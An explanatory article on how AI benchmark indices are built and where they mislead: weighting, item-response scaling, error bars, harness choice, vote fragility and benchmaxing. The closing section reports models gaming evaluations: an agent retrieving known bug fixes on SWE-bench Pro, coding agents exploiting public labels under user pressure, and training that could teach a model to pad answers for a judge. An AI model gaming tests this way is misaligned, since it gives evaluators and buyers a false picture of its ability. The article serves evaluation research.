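GLUE and SuperGLUE consist mostly of similar language tasks, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science questions. One of OpenLLM's 100 models could move about 85 places in the ranking. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped order was 0.96.

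These are worst cases, and the search could cut a task to about 1% of its original weight, which is nearly the same as deleting it. Few people would call that an irrelevant change. A milder version of the experiment is more telling because it kept at least half of every task intact, so no task's weight could fall by more than half. Reasonable people might easily disagree by that much. Even then, 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM swapped order, and one model moved about 45 places.

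Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of models on eleven benchmarks that use win rates, then added weaker models. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model in the top fifth moved by at least half the possible distance. However, seven of the eleven cover only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models and half the possible distance is only two places.

The trade-off partly follows from the definitions. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the overall ranking. The more the task rankings differ, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. Adding an unusual test to make an index fairer therefore also makes the index depend more on its maker's judgement. Benchmark makers can check their tests for this with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package based on the study.

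A newer paper, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), measures how much one number can capture about AI agents, using results from 16 systems on more than 50 benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of results that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between systems. This combination explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in individual tasks. Some of the drop is probably noise, since the result of one attempt at one task is partly luck. Still, one number summarizes a system's average scores much better than its chances of success on a particular task.

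### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's composite, the ECI, takes its weights from the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics used to compare people who took different exams. (Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors are from the company.) Every model has an ability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

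predicted score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. If a model's ability is 0.5 above the difficulty, the formula predicts 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and 88% on one with a slope of 4.

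Fitting the formula starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to all abilities and difficulties changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale relative to an easy benchmark called WinoGrande. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

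The method doesn't need a full set of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations. The method fits only the scores that exist, and models tested on several benchmarks link the scores together. A model needs at least four scores to be included.

A plain average would fail on data like this. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini (medium) at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. The model's average would depend mainly on which of the two tests someone had happened to run. Its ECI of about 142 can account for both scores, because one ability value predicts different scores on tests of different difficulty.

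The curve also changes how much each benchmark counts. A small gain in ability moves a score of 50% about five times as far as a score of 95%, so a benchmark that a model has almost solved provides little information about the model's ability and has little effect on the fit. Saturated tests therefore lose influence without anyone having to remove them.

People still choose which benchmarks go in. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The ECI fits all the results together, so new results can slightly shift the scores of old models whose own data have not changed, which is a mild form of the problem with winning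 rates.

### What a single ability hides

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. The estimated abilities also predict a measure outside the data, the time horizons measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

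The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which Greg Burnham found a second dimension in almost the same data. He named it "Claudiness", and models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

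In September 2026, the same kind of split appeared at the top of the index. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led with an ECI of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for some fields. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The field indices use the same scale as the general one, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well in that field as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170.

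A software team that picked Astra for its overall lead would therefore have picked the weaker of the two models at software engineering, at least on these benchmarks. Astra's two field scores differ by 6 points, three times its 2-point overall lead. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, 2 points is about seven weeks of progress and 6 points is about five months. Epoch AI's range for a single model, GPT-5.5 Pro, runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so the overall lead may not be real. Newer models have since taken the lead, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two in its title as the leaders.

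The single-ability assumption is also likely to look better than it is, because the data cover several years and newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading skill among children of all ages, because both increase with age, but it doesn't help identify the best reader among ten-year-olds. A buyer usually compares models released within a few months of each other, and there the shared trend explains much less.

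### Are all points worth the same?

Many people read a chart of index scores over time as a chart of the speed of progress. That only works if every point stands for the same amount of ability, and on most benchmarks it doesn't. The ECI formula shows why. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves in equal steps of ability gets these scores:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
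| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain from the last step | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Progress is steady here, but someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. A weighted average of several benchmarks has the same problem, because the shape of its curve depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the tests contain. We can therefore conclude that a model with 58 index points did better on the index than one with 50, but not that it is 16% more capable, or that a rise from 50 to 58 equals a rise from 20 to 28.

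Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is an improvement on raw scores, because it undoes the bunching near 0% and 100%. But the equal units come from the formula that Epoch AI chose, and the data could not have ruled out a different choice. Replace every ability and difficulty with its exponential, c = e^ability and d = e^difficulty, and the formula becomes

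predicted score = c^slope / (c^slope + d^slope)

An exponential version of the ability scale predicts exactly the same scores as the original. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. On the exponential scale, that steady gain becomes 73% growth a year, because e^0.55 is about 1.73. The same test results can therefore show steady or accelerating progress, depending on the scale.

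This makes claims that AI progress has sped up hard to assess. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' abilities and found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The doubling time of METR's time horizons also fell, from seven months to four, which makes the speed-up more believable than the test scores alone would.

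Time horizons also have the advantage of being measured in hours, which people already understand. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If that still held, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 would mean a time horizon about 30% longer. Each additional point would lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage, so later points would add many more hours than early ones.

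Artificial Analysis' Progress Index uses one continuous scale, which removes the artificial drops that appear whenever the Intelligence Index gets new tests, like Astra's in September. But a continuous scale does not by itself make the points equal, so a one-point gain can still represent more improvement on one part of the scale than on another.

### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

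All these methods assume that a test called "coding" measures coding. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. The paper argues that construct validity has become more important as benchmarks move from narrow tasks to abstract abilities like reasoning.

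Construct validity has several parts. Face validity means that a test looks right at first sight, and content validity means that it covers all the important aspects of the ability it is meant to measure. A test should also agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). A table of scores is enough to check convergent and discriminant validity.

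The Coding category of the Intelligence Index has poor convergent validity, at least for one model. In the version 5.0 results, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was at least 18 points behind the leader on the category's other test, FrontierCode 2.0. Operating a command line may take different skills from changing a large project's code in a way its maintainers would accept. The tests also use different harnesses, which may account for some of the gap. Either way, Kimi's combined coding score of 44 or less poorly describes its performance on both tests.

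Something similar can happen inside one test. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, while Opus scored 58% and Astra 50% on the knowledge half. Opus's 4-point lead on the test therefore comes entirely from the knowledge questions. HLE-Diamond's category is called General, but its other test, AA-Omniscience, also measures factual knowledge. Together, AA-Omniscience and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond make up 20 of the category's 25 percentage points.

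*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking such groupings with a latent factor model. In its basic form, the model treats each benchmark score as the sum of a contribution from an ability shared with other benchmarks, a part specific to that benchmark, and measurement error. If several mathematics benchmarks really measure mathematics, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on coding tests. The general ECI cannot reveal whether a grouping fails this check, because it assumes that all benchmarks share one ability.

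Some evidence from agent benchmarks suggests that the usual groupings are often wrong. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* hid part of each system's results and tried to predict them. The system's results on other tasks in the same benchmark were the best predictor for 37 of 54 benchmarks, but results from other benchmarks worked better for the remaining 17. A benchmark's name and subject can therefore be a poor guide to which tests it should be grouped with.

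## How much of a gap between two models is chance or test set-up?

Even when a test measures the right ability, its scores depend partly on luck. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 67.2% to 65.2%, a gap of four successes in 198 attempts. That gap could be due to chance in how the models performed on the day or in which tasks the test included. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a second run of the same 66 tasks would give slightly different scores. The benchmark's makers could also have written 66 other tasks, equally hard on average, that happened to suit Gemini better.

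### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have written. A model's score is then an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For a test marked right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

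where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that solves half of 66 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/66), or 6.2 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so this model's true success rate could be anywhere from 38% to 62%. Kimi's 2-point lead is about a third of one standard error.

The n in the formula counts tasks, not attempts. Someone who entered all 198 attempts would get 3.6 points, which is too small, because three attempts at one task reveal less than single attempts at three different tasks. Miller separates the two kinds of chance by working with the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

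variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

K is the number of attempts per question. Repeats shrink only the second part, the luck of the run. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. For a 66-task test, that gives:

| Attempts per task | Variance compared with one attempt | Standard error |
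| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 6.2 points |
| 2 | 67% | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 56% | 4.6 points |
| 6 | 44% | 4.1 points |
| unlimited | 33% | 3.6 points |

On these assumptions, 198 different tasks attempted once each would give as precise a score as 66 tasks attempted an unlimited number of times. Testers still repeat tasks because a good task can take an expert days to write, while another attempt only uses more tokens.

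Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to reduce chance variation between runs. On a true/false question, a model that would have picked the right answer 60% of the time picks it every time at zero temperature, and one that would have picked it 40% of the time never does. In Miller's true/false example, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the whole gain from removing the variation between runs.

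Another mistake is to treat related questions as independent, which makes the standard error too small. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error for MGSM of 0.86 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.62 when they were grouped by problem. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

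### The error in a gap

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so part of their luck is shared and cancels out in a comparison. If r is the correlation between their results across questions, then

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap with pairing equals that of a single score. Without pairing, it would be 41% larger. The stated reduction in variance in Miller's example is one third, but the numbers give one half. Pairing helps most when the two entries are very similar, such as Claude Fable 5.2 at max and at xhigh effort, the two highest entries on Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Pairing requires the results for each task, so readers who have only the two totals cannot use it.

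Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how counting wins can mislead. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on MATH, a large mathematics test, while Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on the coding test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. The standard errors of these gaps are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, so only Galleon's win is clearly more than chance, even though Dreadnought wins on more tests.

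The same mathematics gives the number of questions a test needs. Miller calculates that detecting a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes 969 questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. Correcting the variance in the example lowers the 969 to about 730, but both figures assume that random variation between runs has been eliminated. With one ordinary attempt per question, the number needed rises to about 3,600.

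Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks and three attempts at each, can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. GPT-6 Astra's 19-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on that test is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. This lead accounted for most of Astra's gain over Sol when version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index came out.

### What this means for the Intelligence Index

Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2 and FrontierCode 2.0 have between 40 and 132 tasks each and together make up half of version 5.0.1 of the index. Top models solve roughly half of the tasks in each. If repeated attempts at a task always agree, the standard errors are:

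| Test | Tasks | Error on the test | Weight | Error in index points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 10% | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 6.0 points | 15% | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 7.9 points | 10% | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 points | 15% | 0.65 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined standard error is 1.5 index points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points.

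This figure is rough. It falls to 1.1 points if results from repeated attempts at the same task vary as much as in Miller's example. FrontierCode also gives partial credit, which makes its scores less variable than the formula assumes. But the sum leaves out the other five evaluations. HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, would add almost nothing, while AA-Briefcase could add more. It has only 91 tasks, which are related, like MGSM's translations, because they come from four business scenarios with shared files.

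Artificial Analysis published a much smaller figure for version 4.2 of its index, a 95% interval of less than ±1%. It estimated this by running all the tests more than ten times on certain models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 gives no interval for the index.

The two figures are compatible. The smaller one measures how much the index would change if the company repeated the same tests, while ±2.9 estimates how much it would change with different tasks of the same kind. The larger figure is more relevant to buyers, who will use a model on tasks that aren't in any benchmark. The smaller one may not apply to the new version, because on Miller's assumptions, random variation between runs of the four tests above would by itself come to ±1.3.

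Artificial Analysis does explain this distinction for another of its tests, Code2Video-AA, in which models write code for short product videos. It says the intervals reflect the sampling of comparisons, "not variation across briefs or repeated runs".

The test makers chose these tasks rather than drawing them at random, often to cover many fields, and careful coverage makes a test more precise than a random draw. Someone who wants to know only which model did better on these 308 tasks can ignore sampling error. But selection can introduce a bias that more questions would not remove. Humanity's Last Exam, the older and larger version of HLE-Diamond, selected its questions partly by testing them on GPT-4o and several other models of the time. The test may therefore be unfairly hard for those models, and Artificial Analysis discourages comparing them with others on it.

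With a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, the standard error of a gap on the index is 1.3 to 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by two points in mid-November. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time, so this lead is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better. Its 12-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in version 5.0 is about eight standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

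### Removing two votes

Rankings by human vote also have sampling error. The best American and best Chinese models of March 2026 were 39 Elo points apart, and about 300 votes between them would be enough to distinguish that gap from an even match, ignoring ties. A model with a 5-point lead would win only 50.7% of direct contests, and confirming that lead would take more than 18,000 votes.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. There are too many combinations of votes to test them all, so they estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method can miss cases in which deleting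 even fewer votes would be enough.

Removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets carry extra weight in a Bradley-Terry fit, where each result affects a rating in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the predicted chance of winning. A loss counts for 0.5 in an even match and 0.95 when the loser was a 95% favourite.

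| Dataset | Who judged | Results removed to change first place | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
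| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The result is less alarming than it sounds because the two votes were chosen to have the largest possible effect. Deleting two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mostly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. The basketball data are nearly as fragile, and game results don't depend on voters, so the fragility need not come from careless voting.

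Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench holds up better because experts judged the answers to its 80 carefully designed questions. Expert judging cannot be the whole explanation, because MT-bench also held up far better than the crowd-voted arenas when an LLM judged the answers. Another possible reason is that MT-bench covers only six models, so its top two may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues found that fragility depends on the gap between the ratings.

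Arena also publishes ranks that take confidence intervals into account, so models too close to separate can share a place. This is a sensible but incomplete remedy. In some of the arenas that Huang and colleagues tested, a model alone in first place lost that position after they deleted a small amount of data.

Careless and dishonest votes can also change the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite one experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. In another, a few hundred planted votes out of 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking.

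### One model, two harnesses

More tasks and votes reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of test set-up. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation behind the test, reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter" harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

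| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, so it is fairest to compare scores within a row. Compared that way, the harness matters most at medium effort. Between medium and max effort, the score rises by 24 points in the standard harness and hardly changes in the other. A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work everything out again from its notes, and more effort partly makes up for the loss.

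The case for the standard harness is that it treats all companies alike. The adapter relies on features that providers build around their models, and these differ between providers. If one company's model keeps its reasoning and another's doesn't, the gap between their scores is partly due to that software. For similar reasons, Artificial Analysis does not use the companies' own document-reading tools for GDP.pdf, because they sit outside the model and users cannot see how they work.

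The case for the adapter is that people who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test meant to compare AI with people should arguably let the model do the same. Developers who buy access to Astra can also use these features, so the higher score is closer to what they would get. On this view, the standard harness tests note-taking as well as reasoning. Note-taking is a useful skill, but most readers don't expect the score to measure it.

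Both arguments are sound, because the standard harness is better for comparing companies and the adapter is better for finding out whether a model can do the task at all. ARC Prize publishes both results, which is the right policy as long as readers don't mix them.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can reverse a ranking. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In another review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. OpenAI's model leads by 21 points when each model's higher published score is used, but trails by about 9 when both use the standard harness.

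### Time limits, answer keys and graders

Smaller details of the set-up can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. SciCode, a scientific programming test that was in the Intelligence Index until version 5.0, runs the code a model writes and checks the results. Artificial Analysis used to stop each program after 60 seconds. In version 4.2 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and began running each program in isolation, because correct but slow code had been failing. Until then, scores had partly depended on how fast the code ran, and perhaps also on how busy the testing machine was.

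Limits on how long a model can work on a task don't always affect its score. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis allowed 250 rounds of commands and at least two hours per task. It found that these limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, and it saw no consistent effect on performance.

File-naming rules can also affect scores. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has a benchmark in which models write legal documents. Harvey accepts documents saved under a slightly wrong name, but Artificial Analysis gives them no credit. Artificial Analysis says this can make its scores lower than Harvey's.

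Wrong answer keys are harder to notice, because the model seems to be at fault. Artificial Analysis later corrected 16 of the 100 answer keys in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Before the correction, a model that answered every question correctly could have scored as low as 84%. A weak model that would have missed those questions anyway loses nothing, so wrong keys tend to narrow the gap between strong and weak models. The effect on the index was small, because AA-LCR had a weight of 5%, which made the 16 questions worth 0.8 index points in total.

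Replacing the grader can change a model's score by more than that. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the LLM judges for three tests, one of which had been using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It chose the new judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, for its agreement with human graders. It also adopted a corrected grader for τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, because the old one had scored some attempts wrongly when they went off course and then recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point on the index and that the same models stayed at the top. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model, which is more than first place's lead over second in November.

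An LLM judge may also favour answers from its own family of models. Code2Video-AA has this risk because its only judge, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, is also one of the models being ranked. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies, which reduces the advantage any one family could get. On the legal benchmark, it checked whether its three judges favoured models from their own families and found minimal bias, but it still averages their verdicts.

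## How do developers raise scores without raising general ability?

Luck and test set-up can change a score unintentionally, but developers also have a motive to raise scores through training. Benchmaxing is training or tuning that raises benchmark scores more than it raises general ability. Evaluators can recognise it by comparing a model's gain on a benchmark with its gain on similar tasks that nobody had seen before. A model that gains 10 points on a coding benchmark and 9 on unseen coding tasks has mostly improved at coding, whereas a gain of only 1 point on the unseen tasks would mean that most of the improvement was specific to the benchmark.

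### Five routes to a higher score

The best-known way is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. This can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of saturation, cites an analysis that estimated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples.

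A developer can also train on near-copies of the test questions, which are tasks with the same format, subject matter and tricks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchleaking" for contamination and "benchmaxxing" for training that targets a benchmark without using its test questions. Both can raise scores more than they raise ability, but making near-copies takes deliberate work and contamination may not, which matters when assigning blame.

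Developers can also raise scores by training a model against a grader similar to the benchmark's. In reinforcement learning, a program or judge scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring resembles a benchmark's, the model learns what the grader rewards as well as how to do the task. The LLM judge for GDP.pdf, for example, is not given the source document. A model trained against a judge like that could learn to mention everything that might be on the judge's list of criteria, since a false statement about anything not on the list would not lower its score. It is hard to say how much this adds to real leaderboard scores.

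Developers can even gain points without any extra training. A training run produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer picks one to release. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the developer tries each on a 66-task test with three attempts per task. On the assumptions in Miller's example, the luck of the run has a standard error of 2.9 points. The best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winning checkpoint's score will be about 4.5 points above the truth. An outside tester who runs the winner again gets fresh luck, and most of the 4.5 points disappear. Any advantage from a checkpoint that happens to suit those 66 tasks remains. (Testing many variants privately on a leaderboard works in a similar way.)

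Finally, a model can exploit faults in the test itself. Some multiple-choice tests let models pick the right option without reading the question. Agents have more opportunities, especially on coding benchmarks built from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, because the fixes may be in the project history or online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports an audit of one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 (max) solved, it had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply once Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. The model could surely have solved some of those tasks anyway. Looking up an existing fix is also sensible for a programmer, but the bugs that people pay to have fixed usually don't have one.

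Models can cheat to raise their scores even when nobody has deliberately trained them to. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, summarises an experiment in which users saw only an agent's score on a public file of labelled data and repeatedly pressed the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, the researchers found 403 runs that exploited the public labels. Stronger models exploited them more often, and agents under more pressure started earlier. Explicitly telling agents not to use the labels mostly prevented this, so a line in the prompt can change how reliable a score is. The problem may also be shrinking, as Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

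### When is training for a test legitimate?

Benchmark makers try to choose tasks that are worth doing. If an index includes customer service at a bank, and developers respond by training their models on it, banks get better models. On this view, an index that covers useful work should influence training, and a developer who ignored it would serve customers badly.

This defence is sound in principle, but it only covers gains that carry over to other tasks. Training on ten thousand requests from many different banks would probably carry over, whereas training on ten thousand variations of the benchmark's one simulated bank would mostly teach the model that fictional bank's tools and rules. There is no sharp line between the two, but the defence clearly doesn't cover training on the test questions themselves, reworded versions of them, or the hidden checks that grade them, because the score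 then no longer predicts performance on anything else.

A developer can buy near-copies of benchmark questions from a supplier in good faith, so intent is a poor guide to whether a higher score reflects general ability. Measuring whether the gain carries over to other tests is more useful.

### Writing the test again

The most direct check is to write a new test that matches the old one and see which models score lower on it. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, had more than a thousand problems of similar style and difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, and in several model families it fell at almost every model size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests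 memorisation. But many of the best models of the time lost almost none.

This design depends on the two tests being equally hard. According to Epoch AI, the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, are written from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern, which limits contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. But DeepSWE's tasks are also longer and harder, so a weak model can fail all of them even if contamination didn't inflate its SWE-bench Pro score.

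A tester can hold difficulty steadier by changing existing tasks slightly. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
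| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Qin and colleagues read the drops as a sign that models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks. They may be right, but an added requirement can also make a task harder for every model. Separating the two explanations requires comparing drops between models, and a difference of 2.5 points on 89 tasks could easily arise by chance. These figures therefore don't show that either model is more overfitted than the other.

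Rewording a question without changing its meaning avoids much of this difficulty. A model that understands the question should do about as well on the reworded version, but one that remembers the original wording may not. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that sensitivity to such surface changes rose with the level of contamination.

### Getting a model to recite the test

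Qin and colleagues also found more direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out the next questions of the test in their original order, with the correct answers. On the programming test HumanEval it even reproduced a typo, "examble". Qin and colleagues counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in its input. They ran the check on four base models and 20 benchmarks, and then recalculated each average with every leaked item marked wrong:

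| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, which is very strong evidence of exposure. WinoGrande provides a useful control because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can construct the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and Qin and colleagues rightly don't count those matches as evidence.

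The new ranking is less reliable than the proof of exposure. It marks every leaked item wrong, which is much too harsh because it assumes the model could not have solved any of them without the leak. ERNIE's score on the science test OpenBookQA falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions could still earn credit, and it answered about 97% of those correctly. On GSM8K it got about 92% of the leaked problems right and 86% of the rest. The leak may have added only a few points, or the remaining questions may also have leaked without the model reciting them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test.

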